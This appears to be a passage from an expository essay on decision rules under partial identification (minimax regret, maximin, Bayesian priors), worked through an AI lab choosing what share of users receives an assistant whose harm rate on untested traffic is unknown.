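Manski's slightly more general version divides a population between treatments A and B. If B could beat A by at most b, and A could beat B by at most a, the share that receives B is b/(a + b). A planner needs to know nothing else about the range. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result, that under fairly mild conditions at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer to any decision that consists of choosing n numbers. A release share is one number, so two scenarios determine it, and here they are u = 0 and u = 1.

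As a result, the lab's answer depends entirely on the ends of its range, which may be the hardest parts to defend. If the lab could justify a ceiling on u above 0.191, the recommended share would be 0.191 divided by that ceiling. A ceiling of 0.5 would mean releasing to 38% of users, and a ceiling of 0.3 would mean releasing to 64%. Evidence that u was probably near the middle of the range would not change the recommended share unless it also ruled out the ends.

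Minimising maximum regret finds the option that comes closest to being optimal in every state, but with bounds this wide, no option comes very close. In the worked example, the partial release has a largest regret of 0.773, which is 19% lower than the 0.955 for holding. Even in the most favourable case, when the possible gain equals the possible loss, a partial release only halves the largest regret.

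The formula treats the bounds as known, but a lab with few tests would have to estimate them from noisy data. It also assumes that 19.1% of use brings 19.1% of the benefit and the harm, which may not be true of a real partial release.

### When a partial release isn't available

A regulator may only be able to approve or reject a system. The maximum regret is then v_U for holding and |v_L| for deploying. Deploying has the smaller maximum regret if v_U is greater than |v_L|, that is, if the midpoint of the bounds is positive. The lab's midpoint is (−4.045 + 0.955)/2 = −1.545, so it should hold, with a maximum regret of 0.955.

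By the same calculation, the answer changes at a ceiling on u of 0.382, twice the break-even rate. Below that, the midpoint is positive and the lab should deploy. This is true even if the ceiling is between 0.191 and 0.382, where the assistant might still do more harm than good and a maximin chooser would not deploy.

The midpoint also appears in an older rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which averages the best and worst cases, weighted by how optimistic the chooser is. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) shows that minimax regret gives the same decisions as this rule with equal weights, as long as the decision maker can choose freely for each type of person.

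### Choosing by user group or use case

A lab rarely has to treat all uses alike. It could release the assistant for office work but not for medical advice, or to business customers but not to the public. If learning the harm rate in one group would not narrow the range of possible rates in another, the lab can apply the midpoint rule to each group separately.

Suppose the lab finds that its untested traffic is unevenly spread. Half of all use is office work, where only 2% of sessions are unlike the tests. The other half is open-ended conversation, where 18% are. The average is still 10%, and the bounds for the two halves average to the original bounds.

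| Use | Untested share | Bounds on v | Midpoint | Decision | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 2% | −0.049 to 0.951 | 0.451 | Deploy | 0.049 |
| Open-ended conversation | 18% | −8.041 to 0.959 | −3.541 | Hold | 0.959 |

The largest regret across both halves is 0.504 per session, compared with 0.955 for holding everything. To achieve this, the lab only has to find out where the untested traffic is, which it may be able to do from usage records, and it doesn't have to learn anything new about u.

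Sometimes the decision maker can't choose separately for each group, perhaps because the law requires a simple rule or because the lab can't reliably tell the groups apart. D'Adamo shows how to score the groups in that case. A group that would certainly gain counts at its upper bound, one that would certainly lose counts at its lower bound, and one that could gain or lose counts at the sum of its two bounds. If the lab had to make one decision for both kinds of use, office work would score 0.902 and conversation −7.082, so the lab would hold both. A group with bounds of −1 and 1 would score zero and not affect the decision.

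This scoring gives the most weight to groups with clear evidence and high stakes. D'Adamo calls this attitude opportunistic, rather than optimistic or pessimistic. In D'Adamo's application to records from an American job-training programme, two versions of the maximin rule assigned training to nobody.

### Weighing the two errors differently

So far the lab has treated missing a benefit and causing a net harm of the same size as equally bad. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to withhold a benefit, and regulators often behave as if they agree. In 2012 the economist Aleksey Tetenov extended the minimax-regret rule to decision makers who weigh the two errors differently.

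Let k be the weight on regret from deploying a harmful system, relative to regret from holding back a useful one. With known bounds, the lab now sets (1 − d)v_U equal to k × d|v_L|, so

d = v_U / (v_U + k|v_L|).

When k is 1, this is the original rule. If k is 3, the lab should release the assistant to 7.3% of users, and if k is 10, to 2.3%. If it can only deploy to everyone or hold, it should deploy only when k is below 0.236. That would mean considering a missed benefit more than four times as bad as an equal net harm, whereas the usual view is that the harm is worse.

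A very large k gives almost the same answer as the maximin rule. Some researchers measure regret against existing practice instead of the best option, and D'Adamo points out that this becomes a maximin rule if existing practice is to treat nobody. A lab that counts only the ways releasing a system could turn out worse than holding it is also using a maximin rule, possibly without meaning to.

The weight k is different from the severity of a harm, which the worked example sets at 50 sessions. Raising the severity lowers the break-even harm rate below one in 50, so fewer systems are worth deploying, whereas raising k leaves that rate unchanged. A lab with a k of 10 would still deploy a system it knew to be slightly beneficial, and would be cautious only while it was unsure. If someone has already raised the severity because causing harm is especially bad, adding a large k for the same reason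 would count that concern twice.

In *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, Zhang, Luo and He (2026) let a loss count for more than a gain in the payoffs. They divide people into those whom a treatment makes better off and those whom it doesn't. Even a perfect experiment gives only bounds on the share of people in the first group, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. If a gain and a loss count equally, the rule is to treat when the midpoint of those bounds is above one half. If a loss counts twice as much, the midpoint has to be above two thirds. With bounds of 0.3 and 0.8 the midpoint is 0.55, so they would treat in the first case but not in the second.

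### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered the fault very serious.

A simpler problem has two states, one in which a new model is safe and one in which it is harmful. Deploying is worth 10 in the safe state and −6 in the harmful one, and holding is worth 0 in both. The largest regret is 6 for deploying and 10 for holding, so the lab deploys. Then the lab considers a third option, withdrawing its existing model. Withdrawing is worth −20 in the safe state, because users would lose a useful service, and 8 in the harmful state, where the existing model shares the new one's flaw.

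| Option | Safe state | Harmful state | Largest regret, first two options only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the new model | 10 | −6 | 6 | 14 |
| Hold the new model | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Withdraw the existing model too | −20 | 8 | | 30 |

The lab now holds, although the payoffs of deploying and holding haven't changed. Withdrawal has by far the largest regret, so the lab doesn't choose it. But the best achievable result in the harmful state has risen from 0 to 8, which adds 8 to the regret of both deploying and holding in that state.

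Allowing partial releases doesn't solve the problem. Given only the first two options, the lab would release the new model to 62.5% of users. Adding the option to withdraw the existing model would reduce that share to 12.5%, even though the lab still wouldn't withdraw the existing model from anyone.

This gives people a way to manipulate the decision. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, someone can always make it win by adding a suitable new option. They worry mainly about firms that compete for public contracts. At the lab, a colleague who favours deployment could reply to the withdrawal proposal by adding the option of a release without safeguards, worth 30 in the safe state and −40 in the harmful one. The largest regret would then be 20 for deploying and 30 for holding, so the lab would go back to deploying.

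The answer can also depend on which decisions the lab takes together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two projects each gain 4 in the same state and lose 3 in the other, and their effects add up. Someone who considered each project separately would approve both, because the largest regret is 3 for approving a project and 4 for rejecting it. Someone who considered them together would approve only one, because the largest regret is 4 for approving one, 6 for approving both and 8 for approving neither. A lab could therefore release two related models if it reviewed them separately, but only one if it reviewed them together.

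### Replies to the menu objection

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, doesn't accept that this is a fault. He argues that advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face, and that how they would have chosen from a different set of options is irrelevant. He notes that Chernoff appealed only to a feeling about what a reasonable rule would do, and never argued that minimax-regret choices lead to worse results. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, objects more broadly to judging rules by their consistency across hypothetical choices, writing that this kind of theory "provides no description of substantively good decisions".

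Manski concedes that minimax regret violates the stricter principle of judging each option only by its own payoffs, kept together as a set. It does so because it compares an option's payoff in each state with the best payoff available in that state, whichever option supplies it. Manski doesn't regard the stricter principle as essential.

I think it matters who controls the menu.

Manski's reply works well for one decision-maker with a fixed list of options. But a lab can nearly always think of more options, such as a delay, a price rise or a withdrawal, and the people who propose them often want a particular result. The rule doesn't specify which options belong on the list.

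Another reply is that most new options don't change how the rule ranks the old ones. Shoppers sometimes show a decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret can never produce this effect, because adding a dominated option doesn't change the choice. More generally, a new option can affect the choice among the old ones only if it would be strictly best in some state. Withdrawal matters in the example only because its payoff is 8 in a state where the other options have payoffs of 0 or less. A colleague who wanted to manipulate the lab would have to defend that 8, and the lab could ask for evidence. But even if the figure is correct, the payoffs of deploying and holding haven't changed, so Chernoff's objection still applies, though to fewer cases.

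The economist Jörg Stoye asked what a chooser would have to give up to avoid the problem. Stoye (2011) put the main decision rules on a common set of axioms, which makes it possible to see where they part. Three of the conditions involved are attractive but conflict:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding an option that nobody chooses doesn't change the choice among the others.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
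- *Symmetry*: without information about probabilities, the chooser treats all states alike, however finely the list divides them.

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Maximin | Independence |
| Bayesian | Symmetry |

The payoffs above show how maximin violates independence. A maximin chooser prefers holding, with a worst outcome of 0, to deploying, with a worst outcome of −6. A coin flip between deploying and withdrawing averages −5 in the safe state and 1 in the harmful one, while a flip between holding and withdrawing averages −10 and 4. The maximin chooser prefers the flip that includes deploying, because its worst average is −5 rather than −10. Minimax regret favors deploying in both comparisons. The largest regret is 6 for deploying and 10 for holding, and the coin flips halve these to 3 and 5.

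Stoye's results don't show which condition a lab should give up. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behaviour that reveals ambiguity, which makes them look less like a mistake. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) instead counts the violation as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. It cites a theorem by Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose axioms lead to rules that consider only the best and worst outcome of each option. Such rules have the serious fault that they can't distinguish between two options with the same best and worst outcomes, even if one of them is better in every other state.

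Combining regrets in some other way does not remove the rule's dependence on which options are available, unless the chooser accepts a prior. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

In a sense, minimax regret already has a prior. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use the standard result that a minimax-regret choice is also a best choice under a *least favourable prior*, the distribution that makes the problem hardest for the chooser. In the worked example, this prior puts 80.9% on u = 0 and 19.1% on u = 1, which makes the expected net benefit of deploying exactly zero. Lim and Park stress that the prior need not represent what anyone believes and that it depends on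 the decision problem. If the lab decided that a harm cancelled the value of 100 sessions instead of 50, the probability of u = 0 would rise to 90.9%, even though the lab had learned nothing about its untested traffic.

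## Regret rules when test results are a noisy sample

The lab in the worked example can calculate its release share of 19.1% because it knows both ends of its range. A lab with fewer tests has to estimate them, so another batch of tests would have given it a different share. It has to account for both sampling error and the gap between tests and use.

In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald published the standard framework for choosing with noisy data. Before the lab sees any results, it picks a *decision rule*, such as "deploy if fewer than five sessions in a thousand did harm". The rule gives a choice for every result the tests could produce. Wald judged a rule by its performance in each state of the world, averaged over all the data sets that could arise in that state. *Expected regret* is regret averaged in this way. To minimise maximum regret, the lab now chooses the rule whose expected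 regret in its worst state is smallest.

### One test result and one gap

Jörg Stoye solved a simple version of this problem in 2012. An evaluation gives an estimate Y of the system's net benefit. Y is normally distributed around μ, the true net benefit under test conditions, with a known standard deviation σ. The net benefit in use, v, may differ from μ by up to k, and the value of k is a linking assumption. Unlimited testing would reveal μ, but the lab would still know only that v lay between μ − k and μ + k.

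Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, set out the solution, which depends on the size of k relative to σ. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the lab should deploy whenever Y is positive and hold otherwise. If k is larger, this simple rule is no longer optimal. One rule that is optimal is to deploy with probability

Φ(Y / √(2k²/π − σ²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

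Suppose σ is 0.2, so the switch comes at k = 0.25. If k is 0.2, the lab should deploy on any positive result, just as it would if its tests matched real use. This includes a result of 0.01, even though that is far from statistically significant. Now suppose k is 1 and the tests give a Y of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.5/0.772), so the lab should deploy with a probability of about 0.74. It could also release the system to 74% of users, which has the same expected regret in this model.

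### Why the optimal rule changes

Consider the simple rule of deploying when Y is positive, and suppose that μ is slightly negative but v is as high as it can be, at μ + k. The lab should deploy, but it will probably see a negative Y and hold. Its expected regret is the benefit it would miss multiplied by the chance of missing it:

(μ + k) × Φ(−μ/σ).

When μ is 0, this equals k/2. As μ falls below 0, a mistake becomes more likely but leads to a smaller loss for the lab. The slope of the expression at μ = 0 is 1/2 − k/(σ√(2π)), which is negative when k is greater than σ√(π/2). When k is that large, the higher chance of a mistake at first outweighs the smaller loss, so expected regret rises above k/2 as μ falls below 0. With σ = 0.2 and k = 1, it peaks at about 0.67, when μ is about −0.22.

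The test's precision makes this worse. Because σ is small, nearly every batch of tests leads to the same decision, so in a bad state the lab makes the same mistake nearly every time. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, explains randomising as protection against being too predictable in this way.

No rule can bring the largest expected regret below k/2. If μ is 0, v may be k or −k, and the test results look the same in both cases. A rule that deploys with overall probability p then has an expected regret of k(1 − p) if v is k and kp if v is −k, and at least one of these is k/2 or more. The rule with the Φ formula achieves k/2. Yata shows that following it is equivalent to adding a random number to Y and deploying if the total is positive. In the example, the random number has a standard deviation of 0.772, nearly four times that of the test. This brings the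 total standard deviation to 0.798, the level at which randomising is no longer needed for a k of 1.

Once σ is below about 0.8k, more testing can't lower the smallest achievable maximum regret, which stays at k/2. If the lab follows the Φ formula, more testing doesn't reduce expected regret in any state, because the lab adds back exactly as much noise as the extra tests removed.

### Every rule is admissible

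A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Statisticians normally discard inadmissible rules before arguing about which of the rest is best. This test is useful when k is 0, because a classic result from 1956 shows that for every rule of a different form, some cutoff rule ("deploy if Y is above c") dominates it.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that if the bounds on v include both positive and negative values for some range of μ, every decision rule is admissible, so admissibility can't be used to eliminate any rule.

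Suppose that rule B dominates rule A, and take any μ in that range. Since v could be positive or negative and the data look the same either way, B must do at least as well as A in both cases. It must therefore deploy at least as often as A, in case v is positive, and no more often, in case v is negative. So the two rules deploy equally often for every μ in the range. When the data are normally distributed, this is possible only if they make the same choice for almost every data set, which means B does not dominate A.

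The theorem also covers many other kinds of data, including counts of harms. In the worked example, no rule dominates the rule of releasing the assistant only if it did harm in more than half of its tests. A result that bad is barely possible when the tested harm rate is low, but the assistant might then be worth releasing. Any rule that withheld the assistant after such a result would do very slightly worse in the states where it is worth releasing.

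The theorem can fail if test errors have a maximum size. Suppose no error can exceed 1 and k is 1. Then v must be positive if Y is above 2 and negative if Y is below −2. A rule that uses this information and otherwise tosses a coin dominates one that always tosses a coin.

With the usual kind of noise, a lab must choose a criterion, such as maximum regret or expected value, before it can reject even an absurd rule. The maximin rule is of little use for learning from tests, because under it the lab normally holds the system back regardless of the results.

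### Choosing among many optimal rules

Minimising maximum regret excludes absurd rules, but when k is large, more than one rule is optimal. Montiel Olea and colleagues found a second optimal rule, in which the probability of deploying follows a straight line instead of the Φ curve. The lab holds if Y is below −c, deploys if Y is above c, and in between deploys with probability (Y + c)/(2c), where c solves c = k(1 − 2Φ(−c/σ)) and is always less than k. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

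When σ = 0.2 and k = 1, c is almost exactly 1. At Y = 0.5, the straight-line rule gives 75%, close to the curve's 74%. At Y = 1, the rule gives 100% and the curve gives 90%, so two labs with the same data and criterion could treat a tenth of their users differently.

Someone who cares only about maximum regret should be indifferent between the two rules. But maximum regret describes a rule only in its worst state, and a lab may reasonably care about the others. To compare rules more fully, Montiel Olea and colleagues define *profiled regret* as the largest expected regret, for a given μ, over all values of v consistent with that μ. The table gives profiled regret for σ = 0.2 and k = 1. Negative values of μ give the same results.

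| Net benefit in tests (μ) | Deploy if Y is positive | Φ curve | Straight line | Coin toss, ignoring Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The curve and the straight line have the same maximum, 0.50, but the straight line is better everywhere else. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide range of values of k and σ, though not for all. The simple rule does best when μ is far from zero and worst when it is close to zero.

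Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the straight-line rule also randomises over a narrower range of results than any other optimal rule of a broad and natural type. Under the straight-line rule, the lab never randomises when its estimated bounds, Y − k and Y + k, have the same sign, and sometimes it doesn't randomise even when they have opposite signs. For example, if σ were 0.7 instead of 0.2, c would be 0.64, so the lab would deploy fully at a Y of 0.7 even though the estimated bounds would be −0.3 and 1.7.

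The worked example gives another reason to prefer the straight line. The lab's bounds of −4.045 and 0.955 correspond to a μ of −1.545 and a k of 2.5, and there is almost no sampling error. The straight-line rule gives a release share of 19.1%, the same as the formula for known bounds, while the curve gives 21.9%. Since the lab knows μ, it can calculate the largest regret from each share, which is 0.773 for the straight line and 0.887 for the curve.

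Statisticians often break ties with a second criterion. When designing hypothesis tests, for example, they first limit the rate of false alarms, then choose the test that detects the most real effects. The lack of a unique answer is therefore a weak objection to minimising maximum regret, provided the lab announces its second criterion before seeing the data. Otherwise it could pick whichever optimal rule gave the share it already wanted.

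### Several tests, and data that aren't normal

A lab usually has more than one test result, and some tests resemble real use more than others. Yata extends the solution to any number of results and to many kinds of assumptions about how much tests may differ from real use. The lab calculates a weighted sum of its results and, as before, randomises only if the bounds are wide compared with the noise.

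Yata considers lines that each connect a state in which deploying is beneficial to its mirror image, in which every effect has the opposite sign. Choosing well is much simpler when the truth is known to lie on one such line. Yata finds the hardest line, where the smallest achievable maximum regret is largest, and shows that an optimal rule for that line has no higher regret in any other state than its maximum on the line.

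Both of the optimal rules described above can put all the weight on a single result. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have already tried. The government assumes that the policy's effect can differ between two countries by at most an amount proportional to how different the countries are. If the largest possible gap in effect between its own country and the most similar one is more than about 1.25 times the standard deviation of that country's result, both rules use that result alone, however precise the other countries' results are. By the same reasoning, a lab with one realistic test suite and several large artificial ones might have to base its decision on the realistic suite alone.

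Yata also finds that the most accurate estimate of v is not always the best basis for a decision. When the optimal rule doesn't randomise, it uses a weighted sum of the test results that has less bias and more variance than the one that minimises the worst-case average squared error. A lab that chose its weights to minimise that error would give too much weight to large tests that are unlike real use.

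Qiu and Stoye apply the theory to education subsidies in Colombia, where students qualified if their ability score and a measure of family wealth were on the right side of two thresholds. The data show the subsidy's effect on students right at the thresholds. Qiu and Stoye considered whether to raise the ability threshold, which would also affect students further away. They tried three increases and three assumptions about how quickly the effect could change with ability. In five of the nine cases, the straight-line rule left the threshold unchanged. In the other four, it raised the threshold with a probability between 6% and 24%. The estimated net benefit of raising it was about −$6,350 per student in every case, so nearly all the variation came from k, which ranged from about $1,000 to $12,000. Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that they chose their assumptions ad hoc.

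All these results treat the estimate as normal with a known standard deviation, which is only approximately true of real data. Averages do become nearly normal as the sample grows, which is the usual justification, but σ also shrinks towards zero while k stays the same. In the limit there is no sampling error left to weigh against the gap, and far too many rules count as optimal. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) avoids this by studying a sequence of problems in which k shrinks at the same rate as σ. The normal model is then the correct limit, and a lab can use its formulas with estimates in place of the true values.

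This approximation is meant for labs whose two sources of uncertainty are of similar size. If a lab has so much data that only the gap matters, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend treating the estimated bounds as if they were exact. This applies to the lab in the worked example even with 10,000 test sessions. Its σ would be about 0.014, so the rule would switch to randomising at a k of about 0.018, and the lab's actual k is about 140 times that.

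### Tossing a coin after the tests

Many people would find it strange for a lab to spend months testing a system and then decide at random whether to deploy it. Qiu and Stoye themselves call randomising a "maybe controversial" feature of the approach. Officials may also find it objectionable or inconvenient to treat similar people differently.

Banning coin tosses doesn't help much, because a lab could get almost the same expected regret in every state by using some irrelevant detail of the data instead, such as the third decimal place of Y. It might then deploy at 0.501 and hold at 0.502. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unnatural and see little value in them. A lab could instead limit itself to cutoff rules, but with σ = 0.2 and k = 1 its largest expected regret would rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

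A deeper objection is that minimax regret offers a guarantee about the procedure, not about the recommendation it produces. Opocher (2026) stresses this point in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature. Suppose again that k is 1 and the tests give a Y of 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, v is then between −0.5 and 1.5. The lab tosses a coin weighted 74% towards deployment, and it comes up "hold". The lab could now be giving up as much as 1.5, even though the average over all possible tosses was acceptable. As a possible remedy, Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case once the data are in, using only the states that are still possible.

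Releasing the system to 74% of users avoids this problem because the lab's regret then doesn't depend on a coin toss. Its regret would be at most 0.39, which occurs if v is 1.5. Under the standard theory, this option is no better than the coin toss, because the theory is based only on average regret, which is the same for both.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging it, so an occasional large regret counts for more than a steady small one. If v is 1, a coin toss between deploying to everyone and holding has the same average regret as a release to half of users, 0.5, but their mean squared regrets differ. The coin toss has a regret of 0 or 1, so its mean squared regret is 0.5. The release to half of users always has a regret of 0.5, so its mean squared regret is 0.25.

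Under this criterion, the optimal choice is always a partial release. The share is

e^(2aY/σ) / (1 + e^(2aY/σ)),

where a depends on k/σ and is never above about 1.23. In the example with a k of 1, a is about 0.2 and the share is 73%, almost the same as before. If k were 0, a would be 1.23 and the share would be 99.8%. The difference from the standard theory is therefore greatest where the gap is small. A lab that minimised average regret would deploy to everyone there, while one that minimised average squared regret would still hold back a few users because of sampling error alone.

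### Finding the rule by computer

Formulas like these exist for only a few problems. Manski has called computation the main obstacle to using Wald's framework, and finding the rule with the smallest worst-case loss is *NP-hard* in general, which means no known method is fast for every case. In 2025, two groups published practical methods for finding approximate answers. Both methods treat the problem as a repeated game between the lab and an imaginary opponent who picks the state.

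In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) start with a list of equally weighted candidate rules. In each round, a computer finds the state in which the current mixture does worst, then reduces the weight of the rules that did badly there. The answer is the average of the mixtures over all rounds. A user can calculate in advance how many rounds are needed for a given accuracy. They tried the method on the normal model with a σ of 1 and a k of 2, where the smallest possible maximum regret is exactly 1. Using 500 cutoff rules and 7,953 rounds, a personal computer reached a maximum regret of 1.003 in about 30 seconds.

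The method in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) doesn't require a list of rules. In each round, the computer finds the best reply to all the states the opponent has picked so far, which is usually easy to calculate. Guggenberger and Huang tested the method on a choice between two treatments with 300 patients on each, where the number of possible rules has more than 13,000 digits. After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes, the maximum regret matched the known answer of 0.00694. But that problem involved only sampling error, so it doesn't show how well the method works when there is also a gap between tests and use.

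Finding the worst state is the slow part of both methods. Guggenberger and Huang search a grid of states, and the search time grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. A lab could easily run this search for one unknown harm rate, but it would need a shortcut if it had separate unknown rates for twenty kinds of use. Most labs will still find the computation easier than defending a value of k.

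### Judging predictions by maximum regret

The same reasoning applies to how machine-learning researchers evaluate predictions. They usually train an algorithm on part of their data and score it on the rest. This held-out score measures how well one trained algorithm predicts the one population that supplied the data. In 2024, Dominitz and Manski proposed replacing it with an evaluation in Wald's style. They would consider every training sample the researchers might have drawn, every population it might have come from, and every population in which people might use the predictions. They would then compare algorithms by their maximum regret.

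One case that they solved, as Guggenberger and Huang note, is prediction with missing data, where the loss is the square of the error. Suppose the lab in the worked example wants to predict the overall harm rate from N test sessions. A *midpoint prediction* takes the middle of the estimated bounds, which amounts to assuming a harm rate of 0.5 in untested traffic. If nothing is known in advance about either rate, its maximum regret is

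¼ × (0.9²/N + 0.1²) = 0.2025/N + 0.0025.

The first term comes from sampling error and the second from the untested tenth of use. They are equal at only 81 sessions, and with more sessions the second term accounts for most of the maximum regret.

The obvious alternative is to predict that the overall harm rate will equal the tested rate. For any N of 50 or more, this has a maximum regret of 0.01, about four times that of the midpoint prediction in a large sample. The alternative would still score far better on a held-out test, because the sessions set aside for scoring come from tested traffic. If the tested rate and the true rate in that traffic are both 0.001, the alternative predicts 0.001, while the midpoint prediction is 0.0509.

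This comparison depends on the assumption that the harm rate in untested traffic could be anything from 0 to 1. If the lab could justify a ceiling of 0.01 on that rate, the overall rate would lie between 0.0009 and 0.0019. Both the tested rate and the midpoint of the new range would then be within 0.001 of the true overall rate, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

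## Choosing by expected value with a prior

Under the Bayesian rule, the lab puts a prior on u and chooses the option with the highest expected net benefit. The choice therefore depends on which values of u the lab thinks are likely, a judgement it doesn't need to make if it minimises maximum regret.

In the worked example, net benefit per session is 0.955 − 5u. Because this is a straight line in u, its expected value depends only on the mean of the prior:

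expected v = 0.955 − 5 × (prior mean of u).

The lab should deploy if the prior mean is below 0.191 and hold if it is higher. A uniform prior, which treats every value of u from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a mean of 0.5 and gives an expected net benefit of −1.545, so the lab holds. If the lab instead uses incident records from earlier releases to set a prior mean of 0.01, the expected net benefit is 0.905, so it deploys.

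Only the prior mean of u matters here. One lab might be certain that u is 0.01, while another thinks there is a 1% chance that u is 1 and otherwise expects it to be 0. Both expect a net benefit of 0.905 and deploy, although the second accepts a 1% chance of a net benefit of −4.045. The expected value of releasing to a share d of users is d times the expected v, so a Bayesian lab deploys to everyone or to no one, unless its prior mean is exactly 0.191, in which case every share is equally good.

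### The case for a prior

The best-known argument for the Bayesian rule is that it keeps choices consistent. In 1954, three years after proposing minimax regret, Leonard Savage published a set of conditions that reasonable preferences might satisfy. One is the sure-thing principle, that if you would prefer A to B after learning that some event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, you should prefer A to B before you find out. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

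A Bayesian lab therefore avoids the menu problem. In the earlier example, where deploying was worth 10 if the new model was safe and −6 if it was harmful, the lab prefers deploying to holding if it thinks the probability that the model is safe is above 0.375. Adding the option to withdraw the existing model can't reverse that preference, although a sufficiently pessimistic lab might choose to withdraw.

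A Bayesian lab can also write its release plan before testing and still want to follow it afterwards. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* that with a single prior, the best plan made in advance always matches the best choice after the data arrive, but that the two generally differ with several priors.

Savage's theorem shows that a consistent chooser acts on some prior, but it doesn't help the lab find a good one. A lab with a prior mean of 0.01 and one with a prior mean of 0.5 can both be consistent and still make opposite decisions.

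A more practical argument is that labs often know something about u that bounds can't express. An engineer who has handled incidents for five years may think a u of 0.5 is very unlikely but be unable to rule it out. This opinion has no effect under minimax regret, but a Bayesian lab can include it in its prior.

The lab can also assign a probability to an assumption instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) examines this approach. Suppose one view is that untested traffic is just like tested traffic, so u is 0.001, and another is that u could take any value, so it has a uniform prior. If the lab gives the first view a probability of 90%, the mean of u is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051 and the expected net benefit is 0.70. The lab should deploy unless it gives the second view a probability above 38%. More testing can shift these probabilities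 only if the two views imply different test results, and even unlimited data can't raise either probability to 100%.

Statisticians make a third argument: in many ordinary problems, every admissible rule is a Bayesian rule or a limit of such rules. Someone who refused to use a prior would then either behave like a Bayesian anyway or choose a rule that another rule dominates. But Montiel Olea and colleagues showed that every rule is admissible when the bounds on v include zero, so the argument fails in that case.

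The Bayesian rule has a good record with sampling error. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) studies a central bank that has to estimate how interest rates affect the economy before setting them. For at least 95% of the parameter values tried in its simulations, a Bayesian rule outperformed the common practice of treating the estimates as exact. The common practice had a median expected regret almost eight times as high as the Bayesian rule's in one version of the problem and three times as high in the other. The data in these simulations could correct a poor prior, but data can't correct a poor prior for u.

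### Why testing doesn't correct the prior

Suppose two labs have different priors for both the tested harm rate and u. Lab A has a uniform prior for each. Lab B starts as if it had already seen one harm in 100 sessions of each kind, so its prior means are 0.01. Both labs see the results of the same 10,000 test sessions, in which the assistant did harm 10 times.

| | Lab A before | Lab A after | Lab B before | Lab B after |
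|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of tested rate | 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| Mean of u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected net benefit | −24 | −1.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The labs' estimates of the tested rate started a factor of 50 apart and are now almost identical. The labs still disagree about u as much as before, so Lab A holds off on deploying and Lab B deploys.

Under Bayes' theorem, a lab updates its prior by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of the data in that state. If the tested rate is t, the probability of 10 harms in 10,000 sessions is proportional to t^10 × (1 − t)^9,990. This expression doesn't contain u, so for a given t, the data don't change the relative probabilities of different values of u.

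Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, shows that a researcher can always carry out a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified quantity, provided the prior probabilities add up to one, but that for some quantities the distribution after seeing the data is identical to the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, therefore divide a prior into a part that data can revise and a part that they can't. Here, the first part is the prior on t, and the second is the prior on u for each value of t.

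A lab can learn about u indirectly if it believes u is linked to the tested rate. Suppose it expects u to be 10 times the tested rate. Before testing, with an expected tested rate of 0.01, it would put the mean of u at 0.1. After finding a tested rate of 0.001, it would lower that mean to 0.01. The tests changed its estimate of u, but they don't show whether 10 was the right multiple. A lab that expected a multiple of 300 would put u at 0.3 after the same tests and withhold the assistant.

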